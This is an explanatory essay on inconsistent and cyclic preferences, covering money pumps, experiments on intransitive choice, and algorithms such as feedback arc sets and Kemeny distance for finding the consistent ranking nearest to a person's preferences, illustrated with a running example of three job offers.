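# Finding the consistent values nearest to a person's inconsistent ones, and breaking preference cycles

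## What are inconsistent values, and what would a nearest consistent set be?

In decision theory's standard model, a person can rank the available options from best to worst. Real preferences are sometimes inconsistent and can't be ranked this way. For example, someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no ranking of the three matches all of their preferences. One proposal is to find the consistent preferences that differ least from the person's own and treat them as a consistent version of the person's values.

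"Values" here means what a person cares about, as expressed in preferences between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, unlike the claim that one thing simply is better than another, and comparative because it compares two items, unlike the word "good" on its own. The entry also distinguishes partial preferences, which concern a single aspect such as pay or prestige, from total preferences, which a person holds all things considered. The example below uses total preferences.

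### Ana's three job offers

Ana has three job offers, A, B and C. She prefers A to B by $6,000 a year, B to C by $2,000, and C to A by $1,000. Each amount is the cut in the preferred job's salary that would make her indifferent between the two jobs.

A person can arrive at such a pattern without any single judgment looking odd. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a similar case, in which an academic in 1955 can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in prestige costs only $500. But the academic also prefers assistant to full, because the assistant post pays $1,000 more.

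A preference relation is the list of which option a person prefers in each pair, with ties and gaps allowed. X ≽ Y means the person finds X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the person strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, the two options tie. If neither holds, there is a gap. For example, two jobs tie for Ana if she thinks they are equally good, but there is a gap if she has no view on how they compare.

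A preference relation is complete when, for any two options X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. It is transitive when X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z together imply X ≽ Z. A cycle is a chain of preferences that returns to its start, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. Some of the links may be ties, but at least one must be strict. Here, a relation is consistent if it is complete and has no cycles. A consistent relation is also transitive, because if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z held but X ≽ Z failed, completeness would give Z ≻ X, and the three options would form a cycle.

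A ranking orders options from best to worst, allowing ties. A utility function gives each option a number, so that X ≽ Y exactly when X's number is at least as high as Y's. For a finite set of options, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), such a function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. Ana's cyclic preferences have no utility function, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), making u(A) larger than itself. When a relation is complete and transitive, one such function gives each option the number of options it is at least as good as. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as utilities of 100, 2 and 1.

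### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is that they can cost a person money for nothing. Suppose Ana holds offer A, and a recruiter can move her between the three employers and keep part of her pay. The recruiter first suggests C in place of A, which Ana prefers by 1, so she will give up as much as $1,000 a year for the move. Next comes B in place of C, which is worth another $2,000 to her, and then A in place of B, which is worth another $6,000. If we write each position as a job and the total she has given up so far, in thousands, she has gone from (A, 0) to (C, 1) to (B, 3) to (A, 9).

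Ana now has the job she started with and just under $9,000 a year less. The loss is not the full $9,000 because the recruiter has to charge a few dollars less than the most Ana would pay for each trade, since at that price she is indifferent. The recruiter can now suggest C again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that a person welcomes individually but that returns them to their starting option with less money.

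The 9 is the sum of the three strengths around the cycle. If Ana's strengths came from a utility function measured in dollars, the corresponding sum would always be zero, because

[u(C) − u(A)] + [u(B) − u(C)] + [u(A) − u(B)] = 0.

In any series of trades that brought her back to where she started, she would lose on some trades what she gained on the others, and she would refuse the losing trades unless the recruiter paid her to accept them.

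According to Gustafsson, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of a money-pump argument in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" dates from a 1965 paper. The argument rests on assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences illustrates with a stamp collector who pays 10 cents for each swap. She must be able to compare combinations of options and money, such as "stamp C and 10 cents poorer", with other things. Each swap she favours must also be worth some further payment to her, however much she has already paid. Gustafsson defends a premise close to the second assumption, that if someone strictly prefers X to Y, there is a slightly worse version of X that they would still choose over Y.

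Ana's preference strengths are in dollars, so they satisfy both assumptions for the first circuit. They are less likely to stay the same after five circuits have cost her $45,000 a year. She might also foresee the third trade and refuse the first, though Gustafsson argues that other pumps work on people who look ahead. It is a separate question whether the threat of a pump gives her a reason to change her preferences.

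### Gambles and the four axioms

Many options are not certain outcomes. A job at a young company is something like a gamble, with one chance of a promotion and another of a layoff. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published conditions on preferences between gambles, where a gamble attaches a probability to each possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory sets out four axioms:

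- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the person finds one gamble at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the person finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's preferences, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
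- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that yields B with some probability and otherwise C is at least as good as a gamble that yields A with that probability and otherwise C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four exactly when they rank gambles by expected utility under some utility function. A gamble's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

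The numbers now represent the relative sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4. The choice of zero point and unit is arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps are fixed. These gaps are one measure of how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. The strengths of Ana's preferences come from a different measure, the salary she would give up, and the two measures need not agree.

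For options without risk, such as Ana's three offers as she sees them, only completeness and transitivity matter. Continuity and independence are disputed, and people's choices between gambles often violate independence.

### The nearest consistent set

The proposal itself is short. A pseudonymous writer, niplav, gives it in general form. Let P be the person's actual preferences, let 𝒞 be the collection of all consistent sets of preferences over the same options, and let d(P, C) be a distance, a number for how much the consistent set C departs from P. Then

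nearest(P) = argmin over C in 𝒞 of d(P, C),

where "argmin" stands for whichever C makes the distance smallest. Several sets may share the smallest distance, and then the formula returns all of them. If P is already consistent, and only identical sets are at distance zero from each other, the formula returns P unchanged.

Ana could easily make her preferences consistent by declaring all three jobs equally good, but this would discard everything she thinks about them. The resulting relation would be complete and have no cycle, and no recruiter could pump her, since she would never pay to move. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav aims to keep as much of the original structure as possible, so blanket indifference would make little sense as an answer. We therefore need to minimize the distance between the result and the person's original preferences.

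To apply the formula to Ana, we must first decide what goes into P, what belongs in 𝒞 and how to define d.

The data in P could be only the directions of her preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). The three jobs are then indistinguishable, since each beats one and loses to another. P could also include the strengths 6, 2 and 1, which break the symmetry. Or it could be a record of what Ana actually picks when she has certain jobs to choose from. This last option is closest to revealed preference theory, an approach popular among economists in which preferences represent choices. On that view her preferences are automatically complete, because Ana has to pick something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. A person can lack such a judgment, so her preferences could be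 incomplete.

A list of pairwise preferences also can't show when a choice between two options depends on a third. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, a polite dinner guest takes nothing when offered the last apple or nothing, but takes the apple when an orange is also on offer. The list has only one entry for the apple and nothing, so it can't record both choices. niplav includes reversals of this kind among the inconsistencies that a diagram of pairwise preferences cannot encode.

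Even the description of the options is open to dispute. Ana may be thinking mostly about pay when she compares A with C, and mostly about prestige when she compares A with B. Larry Temkin and others have argued that we have no reason to expect preferences to be transitive when the feature that stands out most changes from pair to pair. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how an option appears to the person, a full description of the option should include that change. If we apply this strictly, "C when the alternative is A" becomes a different option from "C when the alternative is B", and Ana's cycle disappears before we measure the distance to any consistent set.

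The contents of 𝒞 depend on the standard of consistency chosen. Three options allow 64 preference relations, because each of the three pairs can be ranked either way, tied, or left unranked. Only 13 of the 64 are consistent in the sense used here, and 6 of those have no ties. niplav's main method admits only rankings without ties, so for Ana it would search through six candidates. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, ask only that a person be able to fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or any other rational requirement. Under that laxer standard, a result that left two of Ana's jobs unranked relative to each other could qualify. For gambles, the usual standard is the four axioms. niplav (2023) adopted them "purely out of convenience" and did not endorse them as an ideal of rationality.

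The standard for consistency can also be so loose that any preferences meet it. The Alignment Forum post *consistencies as meta preferences* points out that inconsistent preferences can always be made consistent by letting them depend on the time or some other variable. If Ana prefers A to B on Monday and C to A on Friday, we can call this a conflict or say that her values are consistent but depend on the day of the week. The post concludes that people use their meta-preferences, their preferences about which of their preferences to keep, to decide what counts as consistent. That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that a person's values partly determine the standard used to make them consistent.

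The distance d can also be defined in several ways. niplav draws preferences as arrows between options and adds 1 to the distance for each arrow deleted or added. Overturning a preference therefore adds 2, and ranking a pair that the person had left blank adds 1. Other weights are defensible. Inventing an opinion that Ana never held might be a greater liberty than correcting one she did hold, and niplav's earlier draft leaves open whether adding information to a preference relation is a larger change than removing it. Ana has no blanks, but the strengths of her preferences raise a similar problem. A distance could count every overturned preference equally, or it could weight them by strength, so that overturning A over B adds 6 and overturning C over A adds only 1. It could also let the strengths themselves change and add up how far each has moved from the figure she gave.

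## Do people really have cyclic preferences, and what causes them?

Experimenters have been getting people to make cyclic choices since the 1950s, mostly with options designed for the purpose. They still disagree about how many of these cycles reflect a person's lasting preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) wrote that researchers had not agreed that any situation produces systematic cycles, because it is hard to tell a true violation of transitivity from a random error.

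### Marriage partners, gambles and college applicants

*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) reports an early experiment in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and with no ties allowed. X was the most intelligent, followed by Y and then Z. Y was the most beautiful, followed by Z and then X. Z was the richest, followed by X and then Y. Seventeen students (27%) preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In each pair, these students picked the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. May concluded that in many economic situations utility theory cannot reflect people's preferences "even to an approximation".

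Students who tossed a coin for each pair would also produce some cycles. Three choices can come out in eight ways, and two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction. If all 62 students had tossed coins, we would expect about 8 to show the cycle that May found. Since 17 did, coin-tossing is an unlikely explanation. But each student judged each pair only once, so we can't tell whether any of them would have repeated the cycle a week later. The other 45 students had no cycle, even though May had designed the partners to produce one.

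Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, had people make the same choices many times. He counted someone as preferring one option to another if they chose it more than half the time. His first experiment used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
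| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The card for each gamble showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the probabilities were far apart.

Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the 8 whose choices showed signs of a cycle. Over five weekly sessions, each of the 8 chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles, a to e, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. Six of the 8 had cycles, and five of those six had cycles that were statistically significant by Tversky's test. The first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time.

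The cycles were less common when the gambles were spaced further apart. In a follow-up with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky widened the gaps in probability.

In Tversky's second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He again selected the people most likely to have cycles, 15 out of 36, and fitted the applicants' scores to the size of difference each student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples of applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20% he would have expected if each student's underlying majority preferences were transitive. None of the students had noticed their cycles. When Tversky showed one student his, the student said he must have made a mistake, but after hearing the rule that would produce them, he called it a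 reasonable way to choose.

Tversky asked whether reliable cycles can be produced and under what conditions. He said he was not testing whether people's preferences are transitive in general, so his results can't show how common cycles are.

### Can changing rankings explain the data?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober objected in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011) that a person can produce a majority cycle without having a cyclic preference at any moment. They give the example of a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her two of three places to meet. She chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the place closest to where she has just taught, so her ranking on any given day is consistent.

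This account can be tested. Suppose a person always chooses from some ranking without ties, but the ranking may change between choices. Write P(X, Y) for the share of the time they choose X over Y. If they rank X above Y 90% of the time and Y above Z 90% of the time, both must hold at least 80% of the time, and whenever both hold, X is above Z. In general,

P(X, Y) + P(Y, Z) − P(X, Z) ≤ 1.

With five options or fewer, changing rankings can explain a set of choice probabilities if and only if every triple of options satisfies this inequality. The adviser's choices satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% and X over Z only 70% would violate it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices consistently rank X first, Y second and Z third.

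Tversky's first subject chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time. He should then have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or 6 times in 20, but he did so only 3 times. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and found that chance would produce a departure at least as large as his about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight subjects broke the inequalities significantly. They add that Tversky's statistical test was wrong, and that a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne had already found only one significant violation by Tversky's own majority standard.

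Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and coffees. Of the 54 data sets, 36 satisfied every inequality outright. Only two broke them significantly, and both came from the same student. The team also reanalysed 107 data sets from earlier experiments on groups of people and found significant violations in four, about as many as chance would produce.

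These results show that we don't need cyclic preferences to explain most of the data, but not that the students had a consistent ranking every time they chose. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a model in which people switch between cyclic preferences might also fit.

Later experiments had mixed results. *Transitive Mate Preferences* returned to May's subject by asking people to choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, and the four transitive models it tested fit their choices better than the four that allowed cycles. But *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) used lotteries designed to encourage cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations based on random but transitive choice.

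### How close most people are to consistent

Some recent studies measure how far each person is from consistency, rather than only testing for cycles. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, offered 138 people 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards, and let them choose more than one pair if they liked several equally. For each person, he found the smallest number of choices he had to drop so that a single ranking, possibly with ties, explained the rest.

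On average he had to drop 10.8 of the 50 choices, or 22%. He classed 100 of the 138 people (72%) as close to consistent because they needed no more than 15 choices dropped. That limit is generous, at almost a third of a person's choices, but people were still far from random. The most consistent of 10,000 simulated people who chose at random needed 25 choices dropped. Ties matter here too, since 83% of the 100 had at least one tie in their best-fitting ranking.

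People choose more consistently when they have fewer options. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, analysed two experiments, one with 4 options and 11 menus and the other with 5 options and 16 menus. In both, most people made choices that all fit a single ranking of the options.

The evidence suggests that most people are roughly consistent about ordinary goods, and that stable cycles are uncommon but more likely when the options are designed to produce them. These cycles could have several causes.

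### What produces a cycle?

One cause is a conflict between criteria, as in May's experiment. Each criterion ranks the partners consistently, but a student who goes with the majority of criteria in each pair ends up with a cycle. This is the paradox the Marquis de Condorcet described for elections in 1785, with criteria in place of voters. A cycle can also arise when the options differ only in money. Suppose each of three lotteries pays one of three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 for the first, $1, $6 or $8 for the second, and $3, $5 or $7 for the third. All three pay $5 on average. The first has a 5/9 chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third, and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences.

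People also ignore differences that are too small to notice or care about. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce described these preferences as semiorders. In a semiorder, each option has a value, but the person prefers X to Y only if X's value exceeds Y's by more than some threshold. Suppose Ana, who has the three job offers, notices differences in commuting time only when they exceed 5 minutes. She is indifferent between commutes of 30 and 34 minutes and between 34 and 38, but she prefers 30 to 38. This counts as a cycle, although two of its three links are ties.

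If a second criterion breaks those ties, every preference in the cycle becomes strict. In an example adapted from Tversky's paper, an employer compares applicants two at a time. If their intelligence test scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer prefers the one with the higher score, and otherwise the one with more experience. Three applicants have scores of 120, 123 and 126, and 6, 4 and 2 years of experience respectively. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third because of their experience, but the third to the first because of their scores.

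Tversky thought people use rules like this outside the laboratory too. He describes a buyer who plans to pay $2,089 for a basic car and then adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, each of which seems cheap next to the price of the car. The total reaches $2,593, and the buyer realises he would rather have the basic car than spend $504 on extras.

A person can take every difference into account and still have cyclic preferences. Tversky considered people who compare two options feature by feature, turn each difference into an advantage for one option, and add up the advantages. He proved that with three or more features, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference, measured on some scale of value for that feature. If small differences count for less than their proportional share, some of the possible options will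 form a cycle.

The way someone presents a choice can also produce a cycle. Suppose the recruiter's letter comparing A with C opens with the salaries, while his letters comparing the other pairs open with the job titles. Ana might then prefer C to A only because that letter put the salaries first. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, suggest that cycles tend to come from comparisons a person finds hard. Presentation probably influences those comparisons most.

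The last cause is error. Suppose Ana really ranks the jobs A, B, C but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. She ends up with a cycle if she gets only A against C wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if she gets A against C right and the other two pairs wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). These add up to e(1 − e), so with an error rate of 10% she has a cycle 9% of the time. She makes at least one error 27% of the time, so looking for cycles would catch only about a third of the cases with errors. In the rest, her answers form a consistent ranking that is wrong.

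### Describing the options more finely

Some apparent cycles may come from describing the options too coarsely. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome gives the example of a man named Maurice. Maurice prefers a trip to Rome to a mountaineering trip, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks staying would be cowardly.

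This looks like a cycle of home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. But Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is not the same as staying at home after turning down the mountains, since only the second is cowardly. He then has four options, which he ranks consistently from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

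The reply seems reasonable for Maurice, but without some limit it would work for everyone. As with Ana's jobs earlier, we could describe every option by the alternative it is compared with. Each redescribed option would then appear in only one comparison, so the preferences couldn't form a cycle. Nobody could violate transitivity, and everyone's nearest consistent set would be the preferences they already have.

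Letting preferences change over time, as in Ana's Monday and Friday choices, removes cycles just as easily. Tversky noted that the car buyer might have changed his mind about what the extras were worth, but he warned that using this explanation where it doesn't apply would hide genuine cycles.

Broome therefore argues that we should treat two options as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's two ways of staying at home pass this test if it is reasonable for him to care about being a coward. If turning down a mountaineering holiday isn't cowardly, they may fail, and then his preferences are cyclic after all. So we can't decide whether someone is inconsistent without first deciding what it is reasonable for them to care about. If the only difference between Ana's "C instead of A" and "C instead of B" is how much the salary stands out, it's hard to see why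 she should care, and her cycle remains.

### Errors around a ranking, or no ranking at all

Suppose a person has a true ranking and gets each comparison wrong with the same probability e, which is below one half. If a candidate ranking overturns k of the n preferences we observe, the probability of those observations, given that the candidate is the true ranking, is

eᵏ(1 − e)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each further overturned preference multiplies the probability of the observations by e/(1 − e), which is less than 1. With an error rate of 10%, each one makes the observations nine times less likely. The ranking that overturns the fewest preferences therefore makes the observations most likely, so it is a sensible estimate of what the person really thinks. A single three-way cycle doesn't identify one best ranking, because three different rankings each overturn only one preference. But if we ask the person about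 each pair many times, the errors should become a minority in every pair, and we should be able to recover the true ranking.

Asking again doesn't help if the cycle comes from conflicting criteria. A student in May's study who gives equal weight to intelligence, beauty and wealth will probably give the same answers every time. We can still compute a nearest ranking, but it will go against two of the three criteria in at least one pair, and the student may have no underlying ranking for it to estimate.

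The adviser is an awkward case in between. She has a consistent ranking each day, but her combined choices over the week again form a cycle, so no single ranking describes what she wants. It would be better to record three rankings and the day each applies to.

When context is the cause, the ranking we recover depends on how we explain the choices. Akgün and Gerasimou consider someone who picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, and who picks X when all three are available. This person might rank the options X, Y, Z from best to worst but overlook X when the only alternative is Z. They might rank them Y, Z, X but notice only X whenever X and Y are both available. Or they might rule out Z whenever Y is available and then choose by the ranking Z, X, Y. All three explanations fit every choice, and each puts a different option first.

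Ana's weakest preference is for C over A. If that preference is a mistake, the ranking A, B, C corrects it and matches what she thought all along. But if she prefers C because it pays more, and she cares about pay as well as prestige, the same ranking discards a preference that reflects her values.

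## Which ranking overturns the fewest preferences?

The simplest way to measure how far a ranking is from a person's preferences is to count the preferences it overturns, which we call the reversal count. For example, the ranking A, B, C overturns one of Ana's three preferences, C over A, so its reversal count is 1. For now, we ignore how strong each preference is and give them all the same weight.

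### From circular triads to reversals

Statisticians began by counting cycles. In *On the method of paired comparisons*, Kendall and Babington Smith (1940) counted circular triads, which are groups of three options where each beats one of the others and loses to the other. Ana's three jobs form one.

We can find the number of circular triads without checking every group of three. If three options don't form a circular triad, exactly one of them beats the other two. An option that beats s others beats s(s − 1)/2 pairs of them, so with n options the number of circular triads is

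d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all the options.

Each of Ana's jobs beats one other, so d = 1 − 0 = 1.

Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a consistency coefficient, which *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method* (2017) describes as one of the earliest and most widespread measures of inconsistency. It equals 1 − d/m, where m is the largest possible number of circular triads, or (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd. A consistent person scores 1. Ana scores 0 because her one circular triad is the most that three options can form.

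The coefficient is a poor guide to how many preferences a person would have to change to become consistent. Suppose someone ranks five jobs consistently, except that they prefer the last to the first. Reversing that one preference would make them consistent. But each of the three jobs in between forms a circular triad with the first and last, so d is 3 out of a possible 5 and the coefficient is only 0.4.

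Slater (1961, *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*) complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting cycles of three only by its simplicity and convenience. He proposed using the smallest number of preferences that we have to reverse to get a ranking, now known as Slater's i. The rankings that need only i reversals are called "nearest adjoining orders". For the person with five jobs, i = 1.

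The mathematician John Kemeny had defined a similar distance in 1959, but between two rankings. The Kemeny distance is the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The ranking A, B, C is at distance 1 from B, A, C because they disagree only about A and B. It is at distance 2 from B, C, A, which also puts C above A.

*How different are we* (Surana, 2025) lists a set of conditions that only the Kemeny distance between rankings meets. The distance must be zero only for identical rankings, be the same in both directions, and never exceed the sum of the two rankings' distances to a third. Renaming the options must not change it. If two rankings agree at the top and the bottom, the distance must depend only on the part in between. The smallest distance above zero must be 1, which only sets the unit.

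These conditions support counting disagreements between two rankings, but Ana's preferences aren't a ranking. The conditions also imply that every pair gets equal weight. Surana notes that some applications may call for a smaller penalty when the two options are similar, or a larger one when the disagreement is near the top. Ana might reasonably care more about getting her best job right than about the order of her ninth and tenth.

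Kemeny's distance is mostly used to combine several people's rankings into one, by choosing the ranking with the smallest total distance from all of them. It also applies to one person with several criteria. In May's experiment, for each of the three pairs of partners, two of the three criteria favored one partner and the third favored the other. A ranking therefore disagrees with one criterion on each pair where it follows the majority, and with two where it overturns the majority. If it overturns r of the majority preferences, its total distance from the three criteria is 3 + r.

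The same ranking therefore minimizes both numbers. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) states this for any number of options, as long as three rankings split two to one on every pair. For May's students, the smallest total is 4, which is reached by the rankings by intelligence (X, Y, Z), beauty (Y, Z, X) and wealth (Z, X, Y). A student who breaks the tie by picking one of these follows one criterion completely, although the cycle arose because they cared about all three.

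### Preferences as arrows

We can draw a person's preferences as a directed graph, with a point for each option and an arrow from X to Y if the person prefers X to Y. A gap is a pair of options with no arrow between them, and a tie is a pair with arrows both ways. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its start.

A feedback arc set is a set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. A minimum feedback arc set has as few arrows as possible. For Ana, any single arrow is a minimum feedback arc set.

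Finding a minimum feedback arc set is the same problem as finding the ranking that overturns the fewest preferences. If we remove the arrows that any given ranking overturns, the remaining arrows all point down the ranking, so they can't form a cycle. The arrows we removed are therefore a feedback arc set.

Conversely, suppose we remove a feedback arc set, leaving no cycles. Some option must then have no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise we could keep following arrows backwards and, with finitely many options, eventually return to one we had already visited, which would be a cycle. We rank the option with no incoming arrow first, take it out of the graph, and repeat with the rest. The resulting ranking agrees with every arrow we kept, so it overturns no more preferences than we removed.

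This way of counting treats every arrow as a separate opinion. Suppose Ana is comparing 20 jobs and prefers the shorter commute whenever the salaries are equal. That principle could produce dozens of arrows, while preferring one particular employer to another produces only one. A method that counts arrows is therefore unlikely to overturn the whole commuting principle, but it may overturn a few of those arrows and keep the rest, leaving preferences that don't follow from any principle Ana holds.

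### Two ways to find the nearest ranking

niplav gives two algorithms in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. Both accept preferences with gaps and ties, and both return every nearest ranking without ties.

One method is a full search, in which the program draws every possible ranking as a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option below it. For each ranking, it counts the arrows that appear in the person's graph or the ranking's, but not both. This count is the edit distance, which adds 1 for each arrow removed or added, as before. The program keeps the ranking with the smallest edit distance, or all of them if several tie.

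Since a reversal counts as two edits, the full search gives these results for Ana:

| Ranking | Preferences overturned | Reversals | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 1 | 2 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 2 | 4 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | 4 |

Three rankings tie for nearest.

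The other algorithm finds every minimum feedback arc set and removes each one from a fresh copy of the graph. It then turns each copy into a ranking by repeatedly removing an option with no incoming arrow and placing it next in the ranking. If several options qualify, it follows every possibility.

Suppose Ana gets a fourth offer, D. She prefers C to D but has no view on how D compares with A or B. There are still three minimum feedback arc sets, each with one arrow from the cycle:

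- Without C over A, the remaining arrows run from A to B to C to D, so the only ranking is A, B, C, D.
- Without A over B, the ranking begins B, C, and then A and D can come in either order. This gives two rankings.
- Without B over C, the ranking begins with C, and A comes before B, but D can go anywhere after C. This gives three rankings.

The program returns six rankings. C is first in three of them, B in two and A in one. C comes first most often only because there are more ways to fill the gaps in Ana's preferences when it does. The higher count isn't evidence that she favors C, because she hasn't given any more support to C over A than to A over B.

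niplav proves that the two algorithms always return the same rankings. The main idea is a count of arrows. With n options, every ranking without ties has N = n(n − 1)/2 arrows, one for each pair. Suppose the person's graph has E arrows and we have to remove m of them to reach some ranking. We keep E − m arrows, so we have to add N − (E − m). The edit distance is therefore

m + N − (E − m) = 2m + N − E.

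N and E are the same for every ranking, so the rankings with the smallest m also have the smallest edit distance. The arrows that the full search removes therefore form a minimum feedback arc set. The staged algorithm tries every such set and every way of completing the graph, so it finds the same rankings. In the example with D, N = 6, E = 4 and m = 1, so all six rankings are 4 edits from Ana's preferences. Two of those edits together reverse one preference, and the other two fill gaps.

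### Breaking Ana's tie

Ana's three nearest rankings put each job first once, second once and last once, so together they give her no reason to choose one job over another. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the directions of her preferences don't distinguish the jobs. Any method that uses only those directions and ignores the jobs' names must treat all three alike.

Allowing ties in the answer doesn't remove the problem either. Of the 13 consistent relations on three options, the three rankings above are still the nearest, at 2 edits each. The six relations with exactly one tied pair are 3 edits away, and so is complete indifference, which adds one arrow to each pair. Complete indifference would be nearest only if turning a strict preference into a tie counted less than a third as much as reversing it, but counting edits makes it half as much.

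More preferences can leave only one nearest ranking. Suppose Ana thinks more about D and decides she prefers B to D and D to A. The graph now has a cycle through A, B and C and another through A, B and D. The only preference they share is A over B, so the single nearest ranking is B, C, D, A, which overturns only that preference. If she had instead preferred A to D and D to B, the shared preference would be B over C, and the single nearest ranking would be C, A, D, B.

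So Ana's best job depends on how she feels about D, which isn't first in either ranking. This makes sense if one of her original preferences was a mistake, because preferring B to D and D to A is some evidence that she really prefers B to A. If her cycle comes from a conflict between pay and prestige, though, it's less clear why her opinion of D should decide which matters more.

### How common are ties?

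In the most extreme case, a person has no preferences at all. Every ranking then requires adding the same number of arrows, so all n! rankings tie (5,040 for seven options).

niplav also computed the nearest rankings for every possible set of preferences over up to five options. The results imply that there is a single nearest ranking in 18 of the 64 cases with three options (28%), 672 of the 4,096 with four (16%), and 103,320 of the 1,048,576 with five (10%). niplav conjectures that the average number of nearest rankings grows without limit as the number of options increases, but couldn't prove it.

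These figures exaggerate the problem for most people because they count every possible graph equally, so on average half of the pairs are gaps or ties. Among graphs with a strict preference in every pair, 75% have a single nearest ranking, whether there are three options or four.

There can still be many ties without any gaps. Suppose a person has 30 options in ten groups of three. They prefer everything in a higher group to everything in a lower group, but their preferences within each group form a cycle. We have to reverse one preference in each group, and there are three ways to do it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 nearest rankings. Muravyov (2013) warns of the same difficulty when Kemeny's method is used to combine several rankings. In this example, all the nearest rankings put the groups in the same order and differ only within them.

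The nearest ranking can also be far from a person's preferences. It never overturns more than half of their strict preferences, because if a ranking did, its reverse would overturn fewer than half. But with enough options, some patterns of preference make every ranking overturn almost half.

### How hard is the computation?

Searching every ranking soon becomes slow as the number of options grows, because the number of rankings grows much faster. A program can save a lot of work by solving the problem for small groups of options first. For each group, it tries every option in first place, counts how many of the others the person prefers to that option, and adds the smallest number of reversals already found for the rest of the group. It keeps the smallest total. The program does this once for each group, and n options form 2ⁿ groups, including the empty one.

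| Options | Pairs to compare | Rankings | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 |
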